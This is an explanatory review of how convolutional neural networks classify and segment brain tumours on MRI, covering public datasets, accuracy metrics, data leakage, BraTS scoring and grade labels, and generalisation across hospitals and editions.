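# Reliability of CNN brain-tumour classifiers on MRI: reported accuracy, BraTS benchmarks and external validation

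## Brain tumour classifiers, the datasets they are tested on and the 96 percent figure

A brain tumour classifier is a program that identifies the type of tumour in an image from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head, or reports that there is none. Many of the classifiers published in the past decade are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which learn to recognise patterns from labelled example images. Their published accuracy on public image collections is routinely between 95 and 99 percent, according to Asare's *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), and figures close to 96 percent recur on collections that differ greatly in size and origin. Whether such a figure would hold for new hospital patients depends on which tumours and scans it is based on, how accuracy was counted, and where the test images came from.

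### Tumours and scans

There are more than a hundred kinds of brain tumour. Primary tumours begin in the brain or its coverings, while secondary tumours, or metastases, are made of cells that have spread from a cancer elsewhere, for example in the lung, breast, skin or colon. *Brain Tumor Classification in MRI Scans Using Edge Computing* (Babar, Lateef and colleagues, 2025) describes the three primary types that dominate research on classifiers. Gliomas grow from glial cells, which support nervous tissue, and range from low-grade to high-grade. The most common malignant glioma, glioblastoma, has a median survival of about 15 months even with surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Meningiomas grow from the meninges, the three layers of tissue between the brain and skull, and are mostly benign, though they can press on nerves. Pituitary tumours grow in the pituitary, a hormone gland at the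 base of the brain. Most are not cancerous, but they can disrupt hormone levels and damage sight.

A brain tumour's position is a good clue to its type. Meningiomas usually lie against the skull, gliomas typically involve white matter, and pituitary tumours lie next to the sphenoid sinus and the carotid arteries. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2015) used this information in *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition*. Their program, which predates the widespread use of CNNs, first used only the pixels inside a hand-drawn tumour outline. Widening the outline by 8 pixels, about 4 millimetres, raised the accuracy of their simplest method from 71.39 to 82.31 percent. A classifier that uses the tissue around a tumour is therefore not necessarily relying on an irrelevant shortcut.

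An MRI scan is a volume, which the scanner delivers as a stack of flat slices. In the scans that Cheng and colleagues collected, each slice is 6 millimetres thick with a gap of 1 millimetre to the next, so a tumour 4 centimetres across appears on five or six neighbouring slices. The slices can run horizontally (axial), parallel to the face (coronal) or from front to back (sagittal). The scanner can also record the same tissue with different settings, called sequences:

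- T1 gives a plain anatomical picture in which fluid looks dark.
- Contrast-enhanced T1 follows an injection of a contrast agent, which leaks out where a tumour has broken the barrier between blood and brain, so that active tumour lights up.
- T2 makes fluid bright and so brings out swelling.
- FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the free fluid in and around the brain, which makes swelling and the edges of an infiltrating tumour easier to see.

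A radiologist reads several sequences together and scrolls through the whole stack, whereas most public classification datasets offer single slices, each in one sequence, with two to four possible labels. The typical 96 percent figure does not come from richer data such as those used in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Brain Tumor Diagnosis*. That study covers 18 tumour types in patients seen at one Beijing hospital between 2000 and 2019, with T1, T2 and contrast-enhanced T1 scans for each patient.

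### From a slice to a score

*Brain tumor classification in MRI image using convolutional neural network* (Khan, Jue and colleagues, 2020) describes a small CNN that illustrates how such classifiers work. The input is a slice of 224 × 224 pixels, stored as a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides 16 filters of 3 × 3 weights over the grid. Each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so its output is high where the image matches its pattern, such as an edge. The network then sets negative outputs to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. Further layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters repeat these steps and combine edges into larger shapes. A block of 256 units combines these shapes into one score *z* per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ)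 / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted class is glioma. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct label on the example images. Many groups start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and adjust it to the scans (transfer learning).

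A classifier's probabilities always add up to one over the classes in its training data, so a network trained only on glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour will divide its probability among those three when given a scan of a metastasis.

Researchers divide their images into three sets: training data to fit the network's weights, validation data to compare settings and decide when to stop training, and test data to score the finished network. In *Interpretable four-class brain tumor MRI classification using a fine-tuned ResNet50*, Veneri (2026) used 4,418 images for training, 1,103 for validation and 1,205 for testing. If researchers pick the best of twenty networks by their test scores, they are using the test data as validation data, and the winning score is partly luck.

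In *k*-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into *k* parts and train *k* times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. With *k* = 5, each image is used once for testing and four times for training. It matters whether they divide the data by patient or by image. Cheng and colleagues divided 233 patients into five groups, so all of a patient's slices stayed together (a patient-level split). An image-level split assigns slices individually, so slices from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets.

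Accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Khan and colleagues tested VGG-16, a 16-layer network with ImageNet weights, on 28 slices, 14 with a tumour and 14 without. It labelled 27 correctly, an accuracy of 96.4 percent. Its one error was a false positive, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it identifies, was 14/14 or 100 percent. Its specificity, the share of disease-free cases that it correctly labels as disease-free, was 13/14 or 93 percent. If the error had been a missed tumour, the accuracy would have been the same, but sensitivity would have been 93 percent and specificity 100 percent.

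With more than two classes, each class has its own sensitivity and specificity. One variant of the 2015 method of Cheng and colleagues recognised 571 of 708 meningioma slices (80.6 percent), 1,326 of 1,426 glioma slices (93.0 percent) and 801 of 930 pituitary slices (86.1 percent). In total it classified 2,698 of 3,064 slices correctly, an accuracy of 88.1 percent. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) defines balanced accuracy as the plain average of the three class sensitivities, which here is 86.6 percent. This is lower than the accuracy because the largest class, glioma, is also the easiest. The gap can be far wider. A program that labelled every slice in this collection "glioma" would have an accuracy of 46.5 percent and a balanced accuracy of 33.3 percent.

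AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher probability than a randomly chosen disease-free one. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for calling a case diseased falls. For example, if three tumour slices get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two normal slices get 0.5 and 0.1, the tumour slice has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. In Khan and colleagues' results, the AUC of every network equals its accuracy (0.96, 0.89 and 0.75 for the three pretrained ones). They probably computed the curve from the final yes-or-no labels. With two classes of equal size, that calculation returns the accuracy, so the AUC gives no extra information.

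All these quantities can come from two kinds of test. An internal test uses held-out data from the same collection as the training data, while external validation runs the unchanged model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Authors do not always distinguish the two. Alemayehu (2025), in *Light Weight CNN for classification of Brain Tumors from MRI Images*, describes a test on 1,311 held-out images as external validation, although those images are the test folder of the same public collection that supplied the training images. Veneri also calls held-out images from one collection an "external test set", but states that no external clinical validation took place. Cross-validation is also internal testing, even with the careful patient separation used by Cheng and colleagues, because all their patients came from the same two hospitals.

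### The public datasets and how they descend from one another

Jun Cheng posted the data behind the 2015 study on Figshare in August of that year as *brain tumor dataset* (2015), which is now in its eighth version, from December 2024. It contains 3,064 contrast-enhanced T1 slices from 233 patients, an average of 13 each, scanned between 2005 and 2010 at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou and the General Hospital of Tianjin Medical University. Of these slices, 708 show meningioma, 1,426 glioma and 930 pituitary tumour. Three radiologists outlined the tumours by hand, and every file carries a patient number, which later collections lack. The files do not record which hospital a slice came from, as Li and Oluwadare point out, so nobody can train on one hospital and test on the other. Every patient in the set has a tumour, so a network trained on it alone gets no examples of normal brains.

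Three other early collections come from Kaggle, a platform for sharing data and running machine-learning competitions. Bhuvaji, Kadam and colleagues (2020) published *Brain Tumor Classification (MRI)*, which most papers call SARTAJ after its lead author's first name. Babar and colleagues count 3,264 images in it, a mixture of T1, T2 and FLAIR, of which 926 show glioma, 937 meningioma, 901 pituitary tumours and 500 no tumour. Br35H has only two labels, tumour and no tumour, with 1,500 images each. The smallest, known as Navoneel after its uploader, has 253 images, 155 with a tumour and 98 without.

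Researchers describe the Navoneel labels differently. Khan and colleagues call the 98 images benign tumours in one passage and normal brains in another. Younis and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Tumor Analysis Using Deep Learning and VGG-16 Ensembling Learning Approaches*, write that the set includes meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumours. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), who audited the public collections in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, list only two labels, tumour and no tumour, which fits how the other two groups used the images.

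Most current work uses a composite dataset, a public collection assembled from several earlier ones. Masoud Nickparvar's Brain Tumor MRI Dataset on Kaggle merges Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H into four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. Its size depends on the release. The earlier one has 7,023 images, with 5,712 for training and 1,311 for testing. Chidambaram and Venugopal (2026), in *BrainFusionNet*, used a version with 7,200 images, 1,800 per class. Asare downloaded the current release in 2026 and counted 7,216, with 5,616 for training and 1,600 for testing. Vangala and colleagues mix the versions up, giving a total of 7,023 but a split of 5,600 and 1,600, which adds up to 7,200. Two accuracies reported "on the Kaggle dataset" may therefore refer to different test images.

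The curator also replaced SARTAJ's glioma images with images from Figshare, according to the original note, which Chaki reproduces in a repost of the collection titled *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*. The curator suspected that the SARTAJ images were in the wrong categories, based on the results of other people's models and the curator's own. There is no mention in the note of a radiologist looking at the images again. The suspicion may well be right, and if so, the mislabelling also affects everyone who trains on SARTAJ directly.

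Asare traced the current release to its sources by comparing every image with the originals using a perceptual hash, a short code that is nearly the same for images that look nearly the same. The total matches across the training, validation and test parts are as follows.

| Class | Figshare | SARTAJ | Br35H | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 580 | 132 | 59 | 1,029 | 1,800 |
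| Meningioma | 794 | 259 | 109 | 638 | 1,800 |
| Pituitary tumour | 746 | 217 | 15 | 822 | 1,800 |
| No tumour | 0 | 196 | 1,620 | 0 | 1,816 |

Almost half of the tumour images, 2,489 of 5,400, have no counterpart in any of the three declared sources. Heavy cropping or other editing could have hidden the matches, or the images could come from somewhere else. Some gliomas match SARTAJ, although the curator meant to replace SARTAJ's gliomas. The method also finds more Figshare meningiomas (794) than Figshare contains (708), and more tumour-free Br35H images (1,620) than Br35H contains (1,500), so either some images occur more than once or the hash matched some wrongly. The bottom row is easier to interpret. About nine in ten of the tumour-free images come from Br35H and none from Figshare, so an image's source already partly indicates its label.

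The composite also mixes axial, coronal and sagittal slices in several sequences, according to Asare. Veneri describes the collection's earlier release as entirely axial contrast-enhanced T1 slices, but the caption of one of Veneri's example images places the front of the head on the left and the top of the head at the top of the image, which is a sagittal view.

Overlap between datasets matters when a paper reports results on two of them. SARTAJ is part of the composite, so a network trained on the composite has probably already seen much of SARTAJ. Vangala and colleagues note that papers using both do not appear to account for this, and that the Navoneel set, because it is so small, often serves as an apparent external test. *BRISC*, by Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues, provides 6,000 contrast-enhanced T1 images with new expert outlines, but these images also come from earlier public collections.

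### Where the figures near 96 percent come from

Khan and colleagues reported their 96 percent in 2020, and papers like theirs helped make the figure familiar. It is the VGG-16 result described above, with one error in 28 slices of the Navoneel set. The paper's text gives the number of test images as 20, while its results table adds up to 28, but either sample is tiny. The Wilson interval for 27 correct out of 28 runs from about 82 to 99 percent, even if the slices were a fair random sample of those a hospital produces. The paper's other scores suggest the same uncertainty. VGG-16 scored 87 percent on the 48 validation images, nine points less than on the test images. The paper's own small CNN scored 96 percent on its training images, 89 percent on the validation images and 100 percent on the test images, and it is hard to see why a network should do better on new images than on those it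 trained on, other than by chance.

Younis and colleagues used the same 253 images in 2022 and also reported 96 percent for a CNN. They set aside 10 percent of the images for testing, about 25, so 96 percent again means a single error. They also report 98.5 percent for VGG-16 and 98.14 percent for a combination of the two networks. Neither figure is possible with 25 test images, because one error gives 96 percent and no errors give 100. In their discussion section, they give the proposed model's accuracy as 89 percent.

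On the Figshare slices, Badža and Barjaktarović (2020) reached 96.56 percent accuracy with an image-level split in *Classification of Brain Tumors from MRI Images Using a Convolutional Neural Network*. Babar and colleagues average 96.69 percent on the same collection over repeated runs, with a best run of 98.04 percent. They also tabulate a dozen results that others published on it in 2024 and 2025, ranging from 94.28 to 99.80 percent. The best result of Cheng and colleagues in 2015 was 91.28 percent, from patient-level cross-validation. Ten years of better networks account for some of the difference, but it is impossible to tell from the accuracies alone how much comes from the way the data were split.

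Veneri's result is the recent one and the most solid of the group. Veneri removed exact copies from the earlier release of the composite, which left 6,726 images, and fine-tuned the 50-layer network ResNet50 on the training part. Accuracy on 1,205 test images was 96.67 percent, averaged over three runs, or about 40 errors per run. With that many images, chance alone would move the figure by only about one percentage point either way if the images were independent, but slices from the same patient are not. It is also hard to explain why the same configuration had an accuracy of only 88 percent on its 1,103 validation images when five-fold cross-validation on the training and validation images together gave 95.28 percent.

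Other papers on the composite report still higher figures.

| Study | Collection | Test images | Accuracy | Images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, VGG-16 | Navoneel, 253 images | 28 | 96% | 1 |
| Younis and colleagues, CNN | Navoneel, 253 images | about 25 | 96% | about 1 |
| Veneri, ResNet50 | Composite, 6,726 images after removal of copies | 1,205 | 96.67% | about 40 |
| Alemayehu, small CNN | Composite, 7,023 images | 1,311 | 98.78% | 16 |
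| Chidambaram and Venugopal, BrainFusionNet | Composite, 7,200 images | 1,600 | 99.81% | 3 |

Every row reports an internal test. Chidambaram and Venugopal also tested their network on scans from BraTS, a long-running series of brain tumour benchmarks. A network that makes three errors in 1,600 images, on a task radiologists find hard, may do worse on clinical scans. Asare contrasts the 97 to 99 percent accuracy reported on curated collections with a study by Raviprakash and colleagues, who used unprocessed clinical scans in several sequences and reported a classification accuracy of 63.10 percent. The studies on both sides used variants of the Swin Transformer, an alternative to the CNN, but their data, class definitions and test procedures differed. The gap is therefore not an estimate of how a classifier would perform outside the public collections, though it is wide enough to raise the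 question.

An accuracy near 96 percent would predict performance in a hospital only if the test met four conditions. Training would have to exclude every slice, and every copy of a slice, from the test patients. The network would have to classify images by the tumour and its surroundings rather than by traces of the file's origin. The test cases would have to resemble the mix the hospital sees, including normal scans and metastases. The accuracy would also have to hold for scanners and patients that had no part in the training.

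## Reading a result obtained on BraTS data

BraTS, short for Brain Tumor Segmentation, is a yearly competition for programs that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. It started in 2012 at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. Until then, research groups had tested their programs on private scans of different tumours at different stages of treatment, which made the results hard to compare, according to *BraTS orchestrator* (Kofler, Rosier and colleagues, 2025). The organisers give every team the same scans and score all programs the same way. Ten teams took part in 2012, 78 in 2020 and more than 1,000 in 2021, according to the organisers' 2025 design document, *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges*.

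For the first nine years, the BraTS task was to outline gliomas on scans taken before surgery. The 2023 edition added meningiomas, metastases, children's tumours and glioma patients from sub-Saharan Africa, and the 2024 edition added gliomas after treatment. A result "on BraTS" may therefore refer to any of several tumours and tasks. It may also come from outside the competition, because many researchers use the public files for other tasks, such as predicting a tumour's grade.

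### How BraTS scores an outline

Experts and competing programs each label every voxel, a cube of tissue 1 millimetre wide, as enhancing tumour (the part that lights up with contrast agent), dead or non-enhancing core, surrounding swelling, or none of these. The organisers then compare the programs' labels with the experts' on three overlapping regions: the enhancing tumour, the tumour core (all of the tumour except the swelling) and the whole tumour (core plus swelling).

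The main score is the Dice coefficient, 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|), where P is the set of voxels that the program marks and T is the set that the experts mark. If the experts mark 100 voxels and the program marks 80, including 72 that the experts marked, Dice is 2 × 72 / (80 + 100) = 0.80. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

Plain voxel accuracy would be useless for judging segmentations of BraTS data. A BraTS volume has 240 × 240 × 155 voxels, or 8.9 million, and the average tumour core among the 7,171 patients in *Automatic and Standardized Surgical Reporting for Central Nervous System Tumors* (Bouget, Faanes and colleagues, 2025) takes up about 30,000. A program that marked no tumour in such a volume would be right on 99.7 percent of voxels and have a Dice score of 0.

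The same border error lowers Dice much more for a small tumour than for a large one. If a program draws its outline one voxel inside the true border all the way round, Dice is 0.90 for a cube-shaped tumour 30 voxels wide and 0.36 for one 5 voxels wide. The organisers therefore also measure the distance between the program's outline and the true one. The 95 percent Hausdorff distance is the 95th percentile, in millimetres, of the distances from points on each outline to the nearest point on the other, so a few stray points have little effect on it. Recent editions add the normalised surface distance, which is the share of the two surfaces that lie within a set tolerance of each other.

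Patients with metastases often have several tumours, and ordinary Dice can be high even when the program misses one completely. If a program perfectly outlines a metastasis of 1,000 voxels but misses another of 40 voxels in the same patient, ordinary Dice is 2,000/2,040, or 0.98. Lesion-wise Dice, which scores each tumour separately and averages the scores, is 0.50. The 2026 metastasis task uses lesion-wise Dice. On the task's 179 validation cases, *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports 0.733 for the enhancing tumour, 0.751 for the core and 0.713 for the whole tumour. These scores are not directly comparable with an ordinary Dice of 0.88 from another task.

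These scores do not measure diagnostic accuracy. A mean Dice of 0.90 does not mean that a program is right about 90 percent of patients. The program may match the experts' outline moderately well in every patient, or almost perfectly in most while missing the tumour altogether in a few. The outline also does not identify the disease. In the 2023 tasks, the experts used the same three labels for gliomas, meningiomas and metastases, so a program could score 1.0 on all three without being able to tell them apart.

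### Which patients and scans are in the files

Most grade classifiers use the 2020 edition. The University of Pennsylvania's *Multimodal Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2020* (2020) describes its data as routine scans from 19 institutions, taken before surgery from glioma patients whose diagnosis pathologists had confirmed. Some of the scans come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American programme that collected tumour samples along with patients' scans. Neuroradiologists reviewed the TCGA scans of 262 patients with glioblastoma and 199 with lower-grade glioma and kept only those taken before surgery, which left 135 and 108 patients. Because these collections require tissue, they exclude patients whose doctors chose to monitor a suspected tumour instead of sampling it.

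Every patient has all four standard sequences: T1, contrast-enhanced T1, T2 and FLAIR. The organisers process these before releasing them. Co-registration aligns the four volumes to each other and to a standard brain template, so that a voxel position refers to the same place in all four. Resampling converts them to 1-millimetre voxels by estimating values between the measured slices. Skull removal then sets everything outside the brain to zero. The details vary by task. Kofler and colleagues list two templates, and for children's tumours and for meningiomas before radiotherapy, the organisers remove only the face and leave the scan in its original position.

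Preprocessing choices can affect what a network learns. Pitarch, Ribas and Vellido (2023), in *AI-Based Glioma Grading for a Trustworthy Diagnosis*, describe a grading CNN by Pereira and colleagues that relied on the border of the brain when its developers standardised brightness over the whole image, including the empty background. When they standardised it over the brain alone, the network focused on the tumour and performed better.

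Every patient in BraTS has a tumour, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how often a program raises a false alarm in someone without one. It also has no strokes, abscesses or patches of inflammation, which can look like tumours. *Weakly-supervised segmentation using inherently-explainable classification models* (2022) adds a "tumour-free" class made up of slices without visible tumour from BraTS 2020 patients. This class has 24,679 slices, alongside 18,276 high-grade and 4,731 low-grade ones. But the tumour-free slices come from brains that a tumour elsewhere may have swollen or pushed aside, and many probably lie near the top or bottom of the head, where large tumours seldom reach. A network could recognise them partly by their position, and success on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on healthy people.

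Even within a patient, the scoring can miss false positives. Liu and Wang's network marked a resection cavity, the hole left when a surgeon removes a tumour, on a scan taken before any surgery. The scoring code skips any region absent from the experts' outline, so this error did not lower the Dice score for cavities.

### What changes with raw hospital scans

A hospital scanner produces each sequence as a separate series with its own slice thickness and angle, and the images still include the skull, scalp and face. Before a model trained on BraTS files can process such a scan, someone has to identify the sequences, align and resample them, and remove the skull, usually with other software.

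Each of these steps can go wrong. Bouget and colleagues trained a network to recognise a scan's sequence with 99.5 percent balanced accuracy, but the other steps are harder to get right. Resampling cannot restore detail that the scanner never recorded between thick slices, and a skull-removal program may cut into a meningioma, which grows against the inside of the skull. Scores on BraTS files do not reflect such errors, because the organisers prepared the files beforehand.

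Kofler and colleagues write that hospitals also commonly acquire only some of the four sequences, while many segmentation models need all of them. Liu and Wang's 2026 program substitutes a second copy of the FLAIR scan when there is no T2 scan. All 1,296 of their training cases and all 179 validation cases had the full set, so their results do not show how well this substitution works. Kofler and colleagues list data conversion and preparation among the reasons clinics have made little use of BraTS programs, even the winning ones.

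### Public training data, leaderboard and hidden test set

The organisers divide each edition's scans into three parts. They publish the training scans with the experts' labels. They withhold the labels for the validation scans, but teams can upload their outlines to a website as often as the rules allow and get a score back. The test scans decide the ranking. In 2020, teams received these scans without labels and had 48 hours to return their outlines. From 2021, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2021* (2021), teams had to upload the program itself, and the organisers ran it on a hidden test set that no participant ever received. The 2025 design document states that parts of the test set had been used in earlier editions, but that the organisers had never made them public.

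A score from the hidden test set is the strongest of the three because teams cannot tune their programs to it. Scores on the validation website are weaker because teams can try several versions and keep the best. Two finishing steps in Liu and Wang's program raised the website's score for resection cavities from 0.532 to 0.549. They then tested both steps on all 1,296 training cases, using for each case a network that had not trained on it. Slightly enlarging the predicted cavities still raised the score, but by a small amount (0.008). Deleting cavities that lay partly outside the brain lowered it by 0.002. The deletion affected only 6 cases, and in one of them it removed a genuine cavity.

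Liu and Wang attribute the rest of the gain on the website to a single deletion, which is plausible because so few cases are involved. About one training case in eight has a cavity. If the same is true of the 179 validation cases, about 22 patients determine the cavity score, and one patient could shift it by as much as 0.045.

Many papers that report results "on BraTS 2020" use neither the website nor the hidden test set. *Brain Tumor Segmentation Based on Deep Learning, Attention Mechanisms, and Energy-Based Uncertainty* (2024), for example, uses 80 percent of the 369 public training cases for training and 20 percent for testing. This is an internal test, so the competition's safeguards do not apply.

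### Classifying grade with BraTS labels

The BraTS training data up to 2020 label each patient's tumour as high-grade or lower-grade glioma, and researchers train networks to predict this label from the whole volume or selected slices. *Convolutional Neural Network Techniques for Brain Tumor Classification (from 2015 to 2022)*, a review, lists this among the most common uses of CNNs on brain tumours, probably because the data are easy to get. The challenge organisers did not ask for grade classification. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2020* (2020), that year's teams segmented tumours, predicted survival and estimated the uncertainty of their segmentations. Grade accuracies on BraTS 2020 therefore come from the public training cases.

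High-grade cases far outnumber low-grade ones, and the imbalance grew from year to year. *Cross-modality Guidance-aided Multi-modal Learning with Dual Attention for MRI Brain Tumor Grading* (2024) gives the counts for 2018 and 2019. For 2020, *MProtoNet* (2023), *Open-radiomics* (2022) and *Brain Tumor Classification from 3D MRI Using Persistent Homology and Betti Features* (2026) report 293 high-grade and 76 low-grade cases.

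| Edition | High-grade | Low-grade | Total | Accuracy of always answering "high-grade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2018 | 210 | 75 | 285 | 73.7% |
| BraTS 2019 | 259 | 76 | 335 | 77.3% |
| BraTS 2020 | 293 | 76 | 369 | 79.4% |

Some papers give other numbers for BraTS 2020. The 2024 segmentation paper with the 80/20 split lists 259 high-grade and 110 low-grade cases. The 259 matches the previous year's count, and 110 is 369 minus 259, so this is probably a mix-up between editions. *Weakly-supervised segmentation using inherently-explainable classification models* lists only 346 patients, 273 high-grade and 73 low-grade. Anyone comparing two accuracies on "BraTS 2020" should check that both papers used the same patients.

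A program that labels every case high-grade is right in 293 of 369 cases, or 79.4 percent, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent. A network that recognises every high-grade tumour but misclassifies 15 of the 76 low-grade ones, about one in five, still has an accuracy of 95.9 percent (354/369). Its balanced accuracy is 90.1 percent.

A held-out test set contains even fewer cases. *Expert Knowledge-guided Geometric Representation Learning for Magnetic Resonance Imaging-based Glioma Grading* (2022) randomly splits the 369 cases 4 to 1, which leaves 73 for testing, 58 high-grade and 15 low-grade. If the network misclassified three low-grade tumours and no other tumours, its accuracy would again be 95.9 percent. It would have recognised 12 of the 15 low-grade tumours, a share with a Wilson interval of about 55 to 93 percent.

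Published accuracies for this task cluster around the values in these examples. *Classification of brain tumours in MR images using deep spatiospatial models* compares eight results, including its own, which range from 74.9 to 97.1 percent, with four between 96.4 and 97.1. Accuracy was the only measure all the papers reported, so the comparison does not show how many low-grade tumours each method missed.

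### Where the low-grade cases came from

If some hospitals supplied only high-grade cases, a network could raise its score by recognising the hospital. The published counts suggest that label and origin are closely linked. Pitarch and colleagues looked up the exact grades of the 76 low-grade cases in BraTS 2020 in the TCGA records and found 65 of them. TCGA's glioblastoma collection can account for at most 135 of the 293 high-grade cases, because the neuroradiologists kept only 135 of its scans, so at least 158 must have come from elsewhere. Labelling every TCGA patient "low-grade" and everyone else "high-grade" would therefore give a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent or more without using the tumour at all.

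The growth of the dataset also suggests a link between a scan's source and the tumour's grade. Between 2018 and 2020 the number of high-grade cases rose by 83 and the number of low-grade cases by one. The University of Pennsylvania says the scans added in 2020 came from 3-tesla scanners. Unless the organisers also withdrew some cases, all 34 cases added that year were high-grade, so field strength may be a clue to the grade. These figures do not prove that any hospital sent only high-grade cases, and a network could use the link only if it could recognise a scan's origin. But a random split of the 369 cases cannot rule out that a network does so, because the same sources supply both the training and the test data.

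Testing each hospital separately would be a better check, but outsiders cannot do this for newer editions. A participant named Woebs asked on the competition's forum where the 2023 cases came from and was told that the organisers would never share which institution each patient came from.

Reuse of the TCGA scans has also led to CNNs being tested on patients from their own training data. *Deep Radiomics for Brain Tumor Detection and Classification from Multi-Sequence MRI*, a 2019 paper on grading, trained CNNs on the TCGA collections and used BraTS 2017 as an "independent" test set, although BraTS 2017 contains the pre-operative TCGA scans. Pitarch and colleagues point out the overlap, which undermines the paper's best accuracy of 97 percent. Since 65 of the 76 low-grade patients in BraTS 2020 are from TCGA, most of the 75 in BraTS 2017 were probably in the training data too. The Cancer Imaging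 Archive, which hosts the TCGA scans, offers a spreadsheet that matches BraTS 2021 names to its own, so researchers who combine the collections can find the duplicates.

### What the grade labels mean since 2021

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades gliomas from 1 to 4. Clinicians traditionally call grades 1 and 2 low-grade and grades 3 and 4 high-grade. In BraTS, however, the high-grade class is glioblastoma, which is grade 4, and grade 3 tumours count as low-grade even though they grow fast and invade the brain. Descriptions differ on whether the low-grade class also includes grade 1. Pitarch and colleagues describe it as grades 2 and 3, while *Assigning a new glioma grade label ground-truth for the BraTS dataset* (2020) gives grades 1 to 3.

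Grade 3 tumours make up a large share of the lower-grade class. Pitarch and colleagues merged BraTS 2020 with two other public collections and obtained 320 lower-grade cases, of which 181 were grade 2, 122 grade 3 and 17 of unknown grade. Telling the grades apart is also much harder than the two-class accuracies suggest. Pitarch and colleagues cite a CNN by van der Voort and colleagues, trained on nine merged datasets including BraTS, that separated low-grade from high-grade tumours with 84 percent accuracy but identified only 17 percent of grade 3 tumours when it had to choose between grades 2, 3 and 4.

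The WHO has since changed the definitions. Its 2016 classification added genetic findings to the appearance under the microscope, and the 2021 edition gave them more weight. An adult tumour now counts as a glioblastoma only if it has no mutation in the IDH genes. Tumours with this mutation generally progress more slowly, and those that look like glioblastomas are now classed as grade 4 IDH-mutant astrocytomas. An astrocytoma without the mutation that looks like grade 2 or 3 now counts as a glioblastoma if it has certain other genetic changes, such as extra copies of the EGFR gene.

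The labels in the BraTS files predate these rules. Some "low-grade" cases may be glioblastomas by today's definition, and the high-grade class may mix two diseases with different outlooks. Counting the cases that would change class requires genetic data, which the two-way label does not include but which researchers could look up for the TCGA patients. Until someone relabels the cases, a network with 96 percent accuracy on BraTS 2020 reproduces a division that neurologists and pathologists no longer use for diagnosis.

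### Tests across populations and editions

The BraTS data come from many hospitals, but that alone does not show whether a program will work at another one. The organisers of a related competition, *The Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2027*, argue that the performance of winning algorithms on real clinical data "often remains unclear", because the competition scans come from a few institutions that acquire them under controlled conditions. Several groups have used BraTS data to measure how a change of patients or scanners affects segmentation.

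Zan Grande, Pitol and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization*, trained CNNs on one BraTS edition to outline the whole tumour and tested them on another, with a separate network for each MRI sequence. They used the 369 cases from BraTS 2020 and about 1,350 from BraTS 2024, and split both by patient. The table below gives mean Dice scores, in percent, on the 2024 test cases.

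| Sequence | Trained on 2024 | Trained on 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | 78.3 | 58.2 | −20.1 |
| T2 | 74.2 | 62.3 | −11.9 |
| T1 | 67.3 | 49.7 | −17.6 |
| Contrast-enhanced T1 | 66.1 | 49.7 | −16.4 |

The loss was small in the other direction. A FLAIR network trained on 2024 data scored 76.2 on the 2020 cases, against 77.3 for one trained on 2020 data. The paper concludes that FLAIR is the most robust sequence, but that holds only in this direction. When networks trained on 2020 data were tested on 2024 cases, FLAIR lost the most and T2 scored higher.

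The 2020 scans are from before surgery and the 2024 scans from after treatment, so the drop combines the effects of new scanners with those of surgical cavities and scarring. The larger 2024 training set may also explain part of the asymmetry. Retraining the 2020 network on 10 to 20 percent of the labelled 2024 data recovered most of the lost performance. All these scores come from slices that contain tumour, so they do not count false alarms on slices without tumour.

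The BraTS organisers run their own test of this kind, the Generalizability Across Tumors task (BraTS-GoAT), which has been part of the competition since 2024. In the 2026 edition, teams train on 1,351 labelled cases of adult glioma, meningioma and metastasis. The 451 validation cases include these three groups and two more, children's tumours and gliomas from sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers do not reveal which group each case belongs to.

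In *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*, Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026) tested nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself from the training data. The same trained network had a mean Dice of 0.906 on 271 held-out training cases and 0.831 on the official validation cases, a difference of 0.075 (95 percent interval 0.052 to 0.098). Kirscher and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the change in population, since the mix of cases and the scoring software also differed. They could study the causes of failure only on the training cases, where the experts' labels are public. Among these, the tenth with the worst segmentations had a median enhancing tumour volume of 1.04 millilitres, against 18.66 for the rest.

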